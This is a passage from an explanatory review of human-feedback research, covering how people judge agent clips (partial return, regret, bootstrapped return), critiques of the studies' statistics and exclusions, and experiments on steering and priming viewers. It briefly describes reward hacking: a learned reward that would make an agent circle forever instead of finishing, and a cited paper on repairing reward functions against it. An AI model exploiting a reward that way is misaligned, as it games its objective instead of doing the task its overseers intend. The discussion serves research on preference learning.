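The accuracy results have a statistical weakness. Solomon and colleagues compared the groups using the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every value in one group with every value in the other. U counts the pairs in which a particular group has the higher value, with each tie counted as half, so it cannot exceed the number of pairs. With one value per person, the same-board and largest-difference groups would form 62 × 73 = 4,526 pairs. The reported U for their overall accuracy is 24,771, so the researchers must have entered individual choices and treated them as independent.

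One person's judgments of several updates are unlikely to be independent, because someone who trusts every update will make the same mistake each time an update makes the agent worse. Treating those mistakes as independent evidence makes p-values too small.

The result for harmful updates would probably survive a correction for repeated answers from the same person. Its U of 3,472 exactly matches 29 correct choices out of 69 in the same-board group and 56 out of 77 in the largest-difference group. If, very pessimistically, everyone who saw a harmful update saw three and answered all three the same way, the 146 choices would count as only about 49 independent choices, and the p-value would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.03. The same-board group's advantage over the largest-difference group on the corrected board, with a p-value of 0.04, could easily disappear.

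Mohanty and colleagues handled this problem in much of their analysis by using mixed-effects models, which give each person their own baseline. The gridworld results for final agents, ratings and letting the agent play don't need this correction, because each person contributed only one value.

The size of U also shows that the analysis left out some choices. If it had included five choices from everyone in these two groups, there would be 113,150 pairs, and a U of 24,771 would mean that the groups' accuracy differed by 56 percentage points, which is far too much to be consistent with the other results. A more plausible gap of 10 to 15 points implies about 210 choices in each group. The missing choices may come from rounds in which the program offered the policy that the agent already had. If so, about 35% of the remaining updates would be harmful, and these groups probably faced much the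 same mix of updates as the control group.

### When the largest difference misleads

The board with the largest difference can point the wrong way even if the viewer judges it perfectly. Suppose a new policy reaches the goal five steps sooner on 17 of the 18 boards, gaining 0.5 points on each. On the remaining board it enters two more lava cells than the old policy and loses 6 points. Its average score changes by

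(17 × 0.5 − 6) / 18 = 2.5 / 18 ≈ +0.14

The new policy is slightly better by the measure used to mark participants. But the viewer is shown only the board where the two policies differ most, which is the lava board. The new policy loses 6 points there, so the viewer rejects the update. A viewer who made no mistakes and saw a random board instead would accept it 17 times out of 18. Rejecting the update would be correct only if the new policy lost more than 8.5 points on the lava board.

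People can also make the opposite error. If the new policy gained 6 points on one board and lost 0.5 on each of the others, the viewer would see a large improvement and accept a harmful update. Solomon and colleagues do not report how often the board they showed disagreed with the average. That figure would help explain why the largest-difference group accepted 27% of harmful updates, since some of those updates may have looked like improvements on the board people saw.

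Rejecting the first update might still be sensible for someone who would penalize lava more heavily than the scoring does, or who relies on the agent on that board. An update can improve a policy on average but make it fail where people have learned to trust it. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes experiments in which a more accurate update made a human-AI team perform worse, because the system no longer behaved as the person expected.

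Unlike DISAGREEMENTS, this method also requires the true scoring rule, because the researchers have to score both policies on every candidate board. Once they have those scores, they can just average them and tell the user which policy is better. The method is still useful for studying judgment or for showing users why a score changed.

Solomon and colleagues suggest combining a replay of the corrected board with the board that shows the largest difference. In the example above, a viewer would probably see a gain of 0.5 on one board and a loss of 6 on the other, and still reject the better policy. To choose correctly, they would also need to know that 17 boards resemble the first and only one resembles the second.

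## What do people go by when they compare two short clips?

Participants in Solomon and colleagues' study watched whole episodes, so they could see how each one ended. Developers who train agents on human comparisons often show segments instead, which are short pieces of an episode that may stop before anything decisive has happened.

Adding up a segment's rewards, the obvious way to score it, leaves out where the agent ends up. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no points. The other avoids a crash but loses points for scraping the wall. The first car has the higher total, although it is about to crash.

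### Two models of the same choice

A preference model is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. The most common one uses the partial return, which is the sum of rewards within the segment:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns a difference x into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

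Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how much a segment's actions reduce the expected return compared with optimal play. If every move has a predictable effect, the formula is:

regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

V\* is the optimal state value, the return expected from a state with the best possible play. The part in brackets is the most the agent can still achieve, counting what it has already collected, so regret is the amount it has thrown away. Lower regret is better, which reverses the order of the subtraction:

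P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step and gets nothing extra for reaching the goal. Two agents start four steps from the goal. One moves two steps closer, and the other moves two steps away.

| | Moves closer | Moves away |
|---|---|---|
| V\* at the start | −4 | −4 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V\* at the end | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |

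The two clips have equal partial returns, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Their regrets differ by 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the clip with the lower regret about 98% of the time. That figure depends on how many points each step takes away. If each step took away a tenth of a point, the prediction would fall to 60%, so researchers fit a scaling factor to people's answers.

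When moves have predictable effects, the two models agree about clips that start in the same place and run to the end of the episode, because no reward can come after those clips. The models can disagree about clips that stop before the episode ends.

Regret is also directly related to policy quality, because a policy's expected regret over a whole episode is the best possible return from the starting state minus the policy's own expected return. In the first lava grid, the best possible quality was 6, the detour policy's was 3 and the shortcut policy's was −3.5. Their average regrets are therefore 3 and 9.5, so regret also ranks the detour policy higher. In contrast, every two-step clip from that grid in which the episode doesn't end has a partial return of −2, however well the agent moves, so someone who judged only by partial return would have to guess between two such clips.

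If moves have random effects, regret is the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a) over the segment's steps, where V\* and Q\* are the state value and Q-value under optimal play. An optimal move adds no regret, even if it turns out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish this from a third model, change in expected return, which includes the effects of luck. In their example, a van enters a tunnel and comes out of another one chosen at random, where it may hit a sheep, so judging the decision and judging the outcome can give different answers. The human study below had no random effects, so it can't show which of the two people go by.

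### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues tested both models on their 10×10 delivery map, with people they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The full rewards were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination, which ends the episode | +50 |
| Hitting a sheep, which ends the episode | −50 |
| Moving on white road | −1 |
| Moving on brick | −2 |
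| Entering a cell with a coin | +1, added to the road cost |
| Entering a cell with a roadblock | −1, added to the road cost |

Coins stay on the map after the van collects them, but a coin can at best cancel the cost of a move. A van that drives into a house or the edge of the map stays where it is and still pays for the road surface.

Participants practiced on other maps that each taught one or two things before driving on this one. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. After the exclusions described earlier, the dataset contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people about 1,245 different pairs.

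It does not include the "can't tell" answers. Fifty people judging 40 to 50 pairs each would give 2,000 to 2,500 answers, so 9% to 28% are missing, presumably because people said they couldn't tell. The models therefore only had to predict answers for pairs that people felt able to judge.

The pairs were also atypical. The researchers had nearly 30 million possible pairs to choose from and deliberately chose many for which the two models favor different segments. This is an efficient way to tell the models apart, but the results don't show how often the models would differ on ordinary clips.

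### How well each model predicted the answers

Knox and colleagues first looked at groups of pairs with the same difference in partial return, 1 point in one group and 2 in another. Within each group, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more, as measured by the change in state value (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). Partial return can't explain this, because the difference between the two segments is the same for every pair in a group.

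The researchers then calculated each model's cross-entropy loss. If a model gives probability p to the segment that a person chose, its loss for that answer is −ln(p). The loss is near 0 for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. They fitted each model's scaling factor to nine-tenths of the data and measured the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested every tenth.

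| Model | Average loss | Accuracy of a simple forecaster with this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 74% |

To make the losses easier to interpret, the last column converts each one into the accuracy of an imaginary forecaster who is equally confident about every pair and is right exactly as often as that confidence implies. It is not the percentage of answers that each model predicted correctly.

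Regret is clearly the better model, but both models leave much unexplained. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable because the researchers counted a "same" answer as half a vote for each segment. The loss on such an answer is −½ln(p) − ½ln(1 − p), which reaches its minimum of about 0.69 when the model predicts an exact tie. If one answer in five were "same", a perfect model would still have an average loss of about 0.14.

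People may also disagree about the same pair, and a model that uses only the clips can't predict both answers. More than half of the 1,245 pairs received only one answer, so it is hard to tell from these data how much of the loss comes from disagreement.

Occasional random answers don't seem to be the explanation, because adding a constant chance of a random answer did not reduce either model's loss. However, the researchers had already removed many inattentive people.

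### Credit for a good starting position

The regret formula gives equal weight to the start value, the partial return and the end value. Knox and colleagues also tried a model that could weight them differently. The weights that best fitted people's answers were:

score = −0.18 × V\*(start) + 0.34 × partial return + 0.32 × V\*(end)

This reduced the loss to 0.55. People gave almost as much weight to where the van ended up as to the rewards it collected, but only about half as much to where it started.

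With these weights, the scores of the two agents that start four steps from the goal differ by 0.32 × 4 = 1.28. If people were as sensitive to each point as they were on the delivery map, they would choose the better mover about 78% of the time, not 98%.

Giving too little weight to where a clip starts can also make the worse clip look better. Suppose one agent starts ten steps from the goal and moves two steps closer. Another starts four steps away, moves one step closer and then steps back. The first agent has no regret and the second has a regret of 2. But the fitted formula scores the second agent 0.2 higher because it started closer to the goal, and predicts that people will choose it 55% of the time.

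Researchers can avoid this problem by starting both segments in the same cell, because the start values then cancel. This is especially important when they compare agents, since a viewer could otherwise mistake an easy starting position for skill.

People's attention to the end of a clip may also explain some of the apparent errors in earlier results, where Mu and colleagues compared people's choices with the rewards in short clips of simulated robots. A viewer might sensibly reject the clip with the higher reward because it ends with the robot about to fall over.

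### Why reward totals may not reveal what people want

Developers often infer a reward function from people's comparisons and then train an agent to maximize it. If people chose by partial return, even unlimited comparisons might not be enough to infer the reward function.

In the grid where each step loses the agent 1 point, each step will earn 1 point if we add 2 points to the reward for every step. This raises the partial return of every two-step segment by 4, which leaves the differences between these segments and the model's predictions unchanged. But the agent should now avoid the goal instead of reaching it, because reaching it ends the episode and the agent stops earning points. A developer who has only these comparisons can't tell whether people want the agent to reach the goal or avoid it.

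This is a failure of identifiability, meaning the data can't distinguish between reward functions that lead to different behavior. Regret avoids this problem because it depends on which actions are best. With the original rewards, stepping into the goal from the next cell has no regret. With the new ones, the same step has a large regret because the agent gives up the points it could have earned by staying out. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the optimal policies if they cover every pair of segments of a given length.

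When people choose clips by partial return, their choices can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 0 points and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 points or losing 10. The gamble gains 0.5 points on average, but if the prize were 9 points, it would lose 0.5. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning above the certain 0, and the certain 0 above losing, with either prize, so their answers don't show whether the agent should gamble. If people answered less consistently, the frequency of each answer would give some information about the size of the prize.

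The first problem had a large effect on the delivery map. Knox and colleagues scored learned policies on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 matches moving at random. From the first 1,437 human preferences they collected, the regret model produced a policy that scored 0.999, while the partial-return model produced one that scored −12.7.

They then collected more comparisons, including pairs in which one segment reached the end of the episode sooner than the other, and fixed the reward after the end at 0. A segment that ends sooner contains fewer moves, so a constant added to the reward for every move no longer cancels out. With the full dataset, both models produced nearly optimal policies. Removing only the pairs with early endings brought the partial-return score back to −12.7.

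The regret model still needed fewer comparisons when each model learned from answers that followed its own formula. In simulations on 100 random delivery maps, with 30 answers per map, the regret model produced a nearly optimal policy on 83 maps and the partial-return model on 73.

Developers have nevertheless trained many successful systems by assuming partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people choose by regret, a program that assumes partial return learns the negative of each action's regret and treats it as a reward. In the grid where each step gives a reward of −1, it would learn a value of 0 for moving towards the goal and −2 for moving away, so an agent that maximizes these values still goes to the goal.

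The mistake can matter if the learned values are too high. Adding 1.5 to both values would not change the predictions for segments of equal length, but a step towards the goal would then earn 1.5 and a step back would lose only 0.5. The agent could earn 1 point each time it stepped forward and back, so it would keep doing this forever instead of finishing.

In 1,080 simulated runs, the researchers compared using the learned values as rewards with choosing the action with the highest value. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the agent could gain reward by going in circles and whether the best policy ended the episode.

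### Did participants recognize the best play?

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal segments from suboptimal ones. Knox and colleagues designed the delivery map to make this difficult. Bad moves, such as driving into a sheep, are easy to spot, but the coins, roadblocks and brick make the best route hard to work out from most cells. The regret model still predicted people's answers better than partial return did.

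This result shows that the model can be useful when its assumption is only partly true, but not that people recognized optimal play. They may have used a simpler rule, such as preferring the van that gets closer to its destination without hitting anything. On most maps, that rule would often lead to the same choice as comparing the clips by regret.

A stricter test would use pairs in which the better route makes less progress toward the destination. Suppose the direct route crosses three brick cells and loses 6 points, while a detour crosses five white cells and loses 5 before the routes meet again. The detour is better by 1 point, but after three steps the van on the direct route is closer to its destination. Someone who looks only for progress would choose the direct route. The fitted formula predicts that people will choose the detour about 59% of the time, so detecting the difference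 would take many answers to such questions.

The strict exclusions also made the remaining participants unusually likely to satisfy the assumption. People who understood the map less well would probably be worse at estimating how much a position is worth. Knox and colleagues themselves say in their 2023 paper that regret does not describe all human preferences.

### When viewers are wrong about the environment

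Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that does not require people to know the best play. It uses the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the viewer's own estimate of the rewards still to come:

score = partial return + V(end)

V has no asterisk here because the estimate can be wrong. In one example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it moving one step left, towards the edge of the grid and away from the treasure. The other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Most people would choose the second clip. But someone who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right might choose the first, seeing it as the start of a shortcut.

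A program built on the assumption that this person understands the grid and chooses by regret will infer that they want the robot to go to the left-hand edge. If the program instead models the choice as based on bootstrapped return, it can attribute the choice to the person's high estimate of V at the edge and still infer that they want the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The program learned the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times as many as the delivery study collected.

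The table below gives their conclusions about whether a program with unlimited data would learn a reward function that matches what people want. The conclusion for people who choose by regret assumes that the program knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
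| Regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in this table, partly because it is flexible. For example, it becomes partial return if every estimate of V is 0. This flexibility also makes it harder to test, since many patterns of answers fit some set of beliefs. Researchers would need to measure people's beliefs separately, such as by asking where the robot will go if it leaves the grid.

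Bootstrapped return ignores the value of the starting state, while regret counts it fully. In the delivery study, the fitted weight on that value was about halfway between the two. Knox and colleagues also tried learning rewards with a version of bootstrapped return that uses the true optimal values. It did no better than regret, but this doesn't test the newer model's main advantage, that it allows for mistaken beliefs.

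### Whose future does the viewer imagine?

The regret formula values the end of a segment as if a perfect player took over from there. Someone judging an agent might instead imagine what that agent will do next. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of regret but argues that the formula should account for the policy that produced the segment. Otherwise, a program may attribute a bad outcome to chance when the agent's policy caused it.

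*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula. For each step, it takes the best return possible before the action and subtracts the return from taking that action and then following the agent's own policy. Suppose an agent is three steps from the goal and moves one step closer, but will waste two steps later. The ordinary regret of its move is 0. This formula gives −3 − (−5) = 2, because the agent will take five steps in total instead of three.

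They argue that people judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue and what else could have been done, and they cite psychological research on both habits. Their method improved language models' results on mathematics and human preference datasets. These results support the training method, but they are only indirect evidence about how people compare clips in a gridworld.

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) propose a model that adds the rewards in the segment to a rough estimate of what the policy being watched will earn afterwards, with no reference to optimal play. They argue that people may not know the optimal policy but can predict how the behavior they have just seen will continue. In the example above, a viewer would only have to estimate that the agent needs four more steps, without knowing that a better agent would need two.

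This is closer to judging a whole agent, since a policy's quality depends on what the agent will do, not on what a perfect player could do from the same cell. But the viewer also has to predict the agent's behavior from a few steps.

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses only what the clip shows. The reward for each action can depend on the next few steps, so a move towards lava could count as harmless if the agent then turns away and as a serious mistake if it continues. Unlike regret, this model gives no separate value to what might happen after the clip ends.

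Several later papers build on the finding that regret predicts people's answers better than partial return. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses the regret model to train a policy directly from comparisons, without first learning a reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human answers by comparing the total rewards of full trajectories, partly because using totals for shorter segments would conflict with the finding. These papers show that researchers find the regret model convincing or useful, but they don't repeat the experiment that supports it.

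New experiments with people suggest that no single model of their preferences will fit every situation. Training people or rewording the question can change which model they follow, and *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that their preferences also depend on how capable they think the agent is.

Researchers could test what people imagine more directly by asking them, after each comparison, to predict the agent's next few moves. If those predictions explained choices better than the optimal state values did, people would seem to be judging the agent by what they expect it to do next. When both clips end in the same cell, regret and bootstrapped return give the two endings the same value, so any remaining effect of the predictions would suggest that viewers expect different things from the two agents.

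## Do instructions and expectations change the judgement?

The preference models so far describe how people choose when nobody has told them how to choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead picked a model first, then changed the screen, the training or the question to make people's answers fit it.

The participants learned the rewards of the delivery map and compared short clips, and the researchers tried to steer them towards judging by partial return or by regret. These two measures can favor different clips. Suppose a van starts on white road, six moves from its destination, with a coin in the cell behind it. In one clip it drives three cells closer to the destination. In the other it backs onto the coin, returns to its starting cell, and backs onto the coin again.

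| | Drives closer | Goes back for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Score so far (partial return) | −3 | −1 |
| Most it can still earn | 48 | 44 |
| Best possible final score | 45 | 43 |

Someone who judges by the score so far will choose the second clip, but someone who judges by regret will choose the first, because the second van has done 2 points worse than it could have.

The researchers measured how often people agreed with each of two rules. One always picks the clip with the higher partial return, and the other always picks the clip with the lower regret. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a control group and the second is for the group they steered towards that rule. Participants could also answer "same", so chance agreement would not be 50%.

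| What changed | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new map | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

### Showing people the numbers

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return while comparing clips. A second group saw each clip's regret, labeled "opportunity cost", and the two scores used to calculate it. The control group saw only the clips. All three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers.

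Agreement rose sharply for both rules, but the groups judged different pairs of clips. Pairs in which one van finished its episode early made up 21% of the control group's pairs, 46% of the partial-return group's and 41% of the regret group's. If the rules predicted every such pair correctly and the numbers on the screen had no effect, the different mix alone would have raised agreement to about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret. The actual figures were 75% and 76%, so the on-screen numbers probably affected people's judgements, but the effect could be less than half the rise shown in the table.

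The researchers also tested whether the steered answers were more useful for training. They split each group's answers into batches, had a program learn a reward function from each batch, and counted how often the resulting policy was nearly optimal. When the program assumed the model people had been steered towards, the steered answers produced nearly optimal policies more often than the control group's answers did at almost every batch size.

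Developers can't use this method in practice, because anyone who can calculate a clip's partial return or regret already has the reward function. The experiment mainly shows how easily a number on the screen can influence people.

### Teaching people a rule

The second experiment tested training, a method that developers could apply. One group learned to work out the "score so far" and another the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips by regret when both start in the same cell. Participants practiced on other maps, with feedback on their choices and advice on how not to choose. Each then judged 50 pairs on the delivery map without feedback. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs, which removes the problem with the first experiment.

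The final question also differed between groups. The control group was asked which path they preferred, while the trained groups were asked which path scored higher on the measure they had learned. The trained groups' question has a correct answer, and people can give it without thinking that the path they chose is better.

Many participants who were told to judge by partial return apparently followed that rule while only partly agreeing with it. When the researchers asked how often participants agreed with their rule, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Yet both groups' answers matched their rule about 75% of the time.

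The rise for regret, from 68.8% to 75.4%, is small for groups of ten. It amounts to about 32 answers, and three control participants who each scored 11 answers lower than the rest could account for it. The researchers' tests also treat answers from the same person as independent, and the uneven exclusions described earlier make the result less certain. The 22-point rise for partial return is much harder to explain in these ways.

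Following the rule more closely did not always make the answers more useful. Regret training led to better learned reward functions, but the program did poorly with answers from the group trained on partial return. The researchers suspected that the clips, which showed random moves, included too few early endings, which Knox and colleagues had found necessary when a program assumes partial return. The results improved when the researchers added 50 comparisons in which one van reached its destination early, which a computer answered using the partial-return rule.

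### Using the rule on a new map

A developer who doesn't know the reward function for a task could still teach people a rule on a practice task. To test this, the researchers trained people on the delivery map and then had them judge clips of a spaceship flying to Earth. On the new map, which had its own rewards, the spaceship lost 5 points for an ordinary move, 15 for crossing an asteroid field and 100 for the worst ending.

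Training carried over for partial return but not for regret. The researchers suggest that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second map tired people out. Participants trained on regret found it harder to focus, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), compared with 1.2 for partial return. The difficulty of the calculation seems a better explanation. People can find the score so far by adding up three moves, but to find the best possible final score they also have to work out the best route from where the clip ends. They rated their ability to do this 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for partial return.

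The control group already agreed with the regret rule 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it, since untrained people already seem to do something similar.

The learned reward functions improved for both rules, even though regret training had not made people's answers fit the regret model any better. The researchers judged these improvements from graphs, without a statistical test. With ten people per group, the improvement for regret may be due to chance.

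### Changing only the question

In the third experiment, the researchers gave everyone the same training and changed only the question they asked. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage them to judge by partial return, and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. They chose both of these questions by ranking several candidates among themselves.

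The question about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points (p = 0.016). The question about decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people already take "prefer" to mean something like "which van is making better choices".

Even after the question about outcomes, people agreed with partial return less often (65%) than the control group agreed with regret (70%). The one-sentence question moved people some way towards a rule they wouldn't normally follow, but much less than training did. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had nine people and the study excluded more than half of all recruits.

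For both questions, the program learned better reward functions when it used the matching model. Rewording a question takes almost no effort, so even a small improvement would be worthwhile.

### Good decisions that end badly

All of these maps were predictable, so a good decision always led to a good position. The researchers therefore added tunnels with random exits to the delivery map, with no extra penalty for using them. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from its destination, because it will probably come out closer, but a bad one when the van is already near.

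Suppose a van's best move is to enter a tunnel with two equally likely exits, one worth 48 points and the other 36, so entering is worth 42 on average. If one van comes out at the better exit and another at the worse one, both have a regret of 0, because they made the same correct decision. A model based on change in expected return, which includes luck, gives the first van +6 and the second −6. The regret model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, while the other model predicts that they will strongly prefer the lucky van.

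Ten people in each group judged clips from this map. Asking one group which path reflected better decision-making did not make their choices match regret more often. Agreement fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, though not significantly. Another group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would draw attention to where the van ended up. Agreement with change in expected return barely rose, from 67.8% to 69.4%. By a statistical measure of fit, this question moved people's choices significantly towards regret instead.

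The control group agreed with the two rules about equally often, so these figures don't show whether people naturally judge decisions or outcomes. The rules can give different answers only when a van enters a tunnel. A better test would use pairs like the one above, in which the vans make the same decision and only their luck differs.

Choosing the lucky van is a reasonable answer to "Which clip turned out better?" But if the question is "Which agent is better?", it is a mistake for anyone who knows that the exit is random, because the exit then carries no information about the agent.

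### What people expect from the agent

People's expectations about an agent can also reverse their judgment of a single step, as MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Participants trained a virtual dog to cross a grid quickly without entering green cells and rated each of its moves on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

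For two episodes, the dog either walked straight through the green cells, avoided them by a slow route, or took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the slow route. Everyone therefore saw the same first step in that episode, but they rated it 9.8 on average if the dog had previously walked through the green cells, −18.3 if it had taken the slow route, and −10.8 if it had taken the shortest permitted route.

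These participants were teaching, so they may have rewarded the step because the dog was improving, not because they thought the step was good. A developer who treats the ratings as measures of quality would get the sign wrong for some of the dogs.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues apply a similar idea to pairwise comparisons. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training AI systems on people's judgments. They propose that people judge each action by what they think the agent is capable of:

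P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(believed advantage of 1 − believed advantage of 2)

The believed advantage of a clip is the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s) over its steps. Both values are for the policy the viewer imagines the agent following, which may not be the best one. If the viewer imagines perfect play, the believed advantage is the negative of regret, and the formula becomes the regret model.

### A road along a cliff

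The main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Suppose the short road is worth 7 points if the car stays on it, a fall is worth −11, and the long road is always worth 3. The two clips stop as the car turns, one onto the short road and the other onto the long one.

If the car falls with probability q, the short road is worth 7 − 18q on average, which is less than the long road's 3 when q is above 22%. If the short road passes three dangerous cells, the long road is better once the car slips more than about 8% of the time at each one. A viewer who imagines a perfect driver will choose the short road, and an imperfect car trained on that answer may fall off the edge.

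If both clips ran to the end instead of stopping early, and moves had predictable effects, only the rewards shown would count, as with the regret model. The formula would then favor the short road whatever the viewer believed, though a real viewer might still think the first car had been lucky.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that people should ideally judge clips by what the agent will be able to do after training on their answers. They also prove that if a viewer misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the error. This worst case assumes that the agent keeps returning to the state where the viewer was wrong, so an error about a state it rarely visits does much less damage. The proof requires noiseless answers and an agent that learns about each state separately.

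### Simulated viewers with the wrong expectations

The researchers tested the idea in a 7×7 gridworld with simulated viewers. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of one edge, with two cliff cells between them. Reaching the goal earns 200 points and falling off the cliff loses 200. The agent moves at random a fixed share of the time, however well it has learned, and the viewer may be wrong about how often this happens.

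A program used the formula above to generate the viewer's answers about 100 random runs, and an agent learned from those answers. The viewer presumably compared pieces of these runs, because beliefs would not affect the ranking of complete runs. The table shows the trained agent's average return, with the best result for each agent in bold.

| Viewer expects | Agent never slips | Slips 10% of the time | Slips 30% | Slips 50% |
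|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slips | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

A correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The fourth, which slips 10% of the time, did much better when the viewer wrongly expected no slips (3.11) than when the viewer's belief was correct (1.47). Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that produces the best trained agent and also describe it as accurate, but for this agent the accurate belief did not produce the best result.

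Accurate expectations also mattered less for the clumsier agents. A viewer who wrongly expected perfect play lost 0.37 points when the agent slipped 30% of the time and 1.09 when it slipped 50% of the time. A viewer who wrongly expected a perfect agent to slip 30% of the time lost 6.21. A viewer who did not know which of the four agents they were watching would do best to assume that it never slipped, with an average return of −0.37, compared with −2.09 for the next best belief. Assuming perfect play is therefore a good default in this grid, although the researchers are right that it is sometimes harmful.

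### Priming people in a driving simulator

The human experiment used a driving simulator, not a gridworld. Before judging any clips, one group watched a video of the car driving safely and overtaking a slower car. Another group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Showing people something that may influence a later judgment is called priming.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same route, but one drove faster and left less room for error. For example, one car overtook a slow driver while the other stayed behind. Participants said how strongly they preferred a clip and how confident they were.

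The researchers averaged each person's extremely confident answers and compared the groups. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). That delta means a random person from the crash group would lean more towards caution than a random person from the safe-video group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so we can't tell which video had the effect.

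### What the exclusions do to the result

The study collected data from 259 people and analyzed 138. Most of the others failed an attention check. To pass, people had to strongly prefer normal driving to hitting a guardrail or running a red light, and also say they were extremely confident. This rule removes inattentive people, but also attentive people who avoid the ends of a rating scale. The researchers then dropped eight more people at random to make the groups equal, which did no harm beyond losing data.

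Using only extremely confident answers is a more serious problem, because people watched the videos first, which could have changed what they felt confident about. Suppose someone would prefer the cautious car in 8 of the 15 pairs and the faster car in 7, whichever video they saw. After the crash video, they might be extremely confident about 6 of the cautious choices and 2 of the fast ones. After the safe video, they might be extremely confident about 4 of each. Among those answers, the share favouring caution would be 75% after the crash video and 50% after the safe one, although the person preferred the same clips both times.

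The researchers defend the filter by saying that, in their experience, online participants who report low confidence are often rushing or not paying attention. They add that they used a strict statistical correction, and that a less conservative analysis would probably strengthen the result. But a strict correction only guards against chance differences, not against differences that the filter creates. Running the same test on all 15 answers from each person would show how much the result depends on the filter.

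The study also can't fully separate beliefs about this car from a general sense of danger. Right after the videos, participants wrote about which skills the car needed, and the group that had seen the crash wrote comments that a language model rated as showing more concern about safety. This suggests the video changed what people thought of the car, but a crash also reminds people that driving is dangerous. Showing a third group a crash involving a different car would help separate the two.

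The study provides moderate evidence that a video can change which answers people are very confident in, and weaker evidence that it changes their preferences. Such a change in preferences would not necessarily be a bias, because someone who has just seen a car drift out of its lane has good reason not to want it to overtake.

For this reason, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people how the current agent behaves before asking them to compare clips. They consider this manipulation only if the examples are unrepresentative. A summary made only of an agent's most critical moments could be unrepresentative even if every clip is real.

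### Preferences as survey answers

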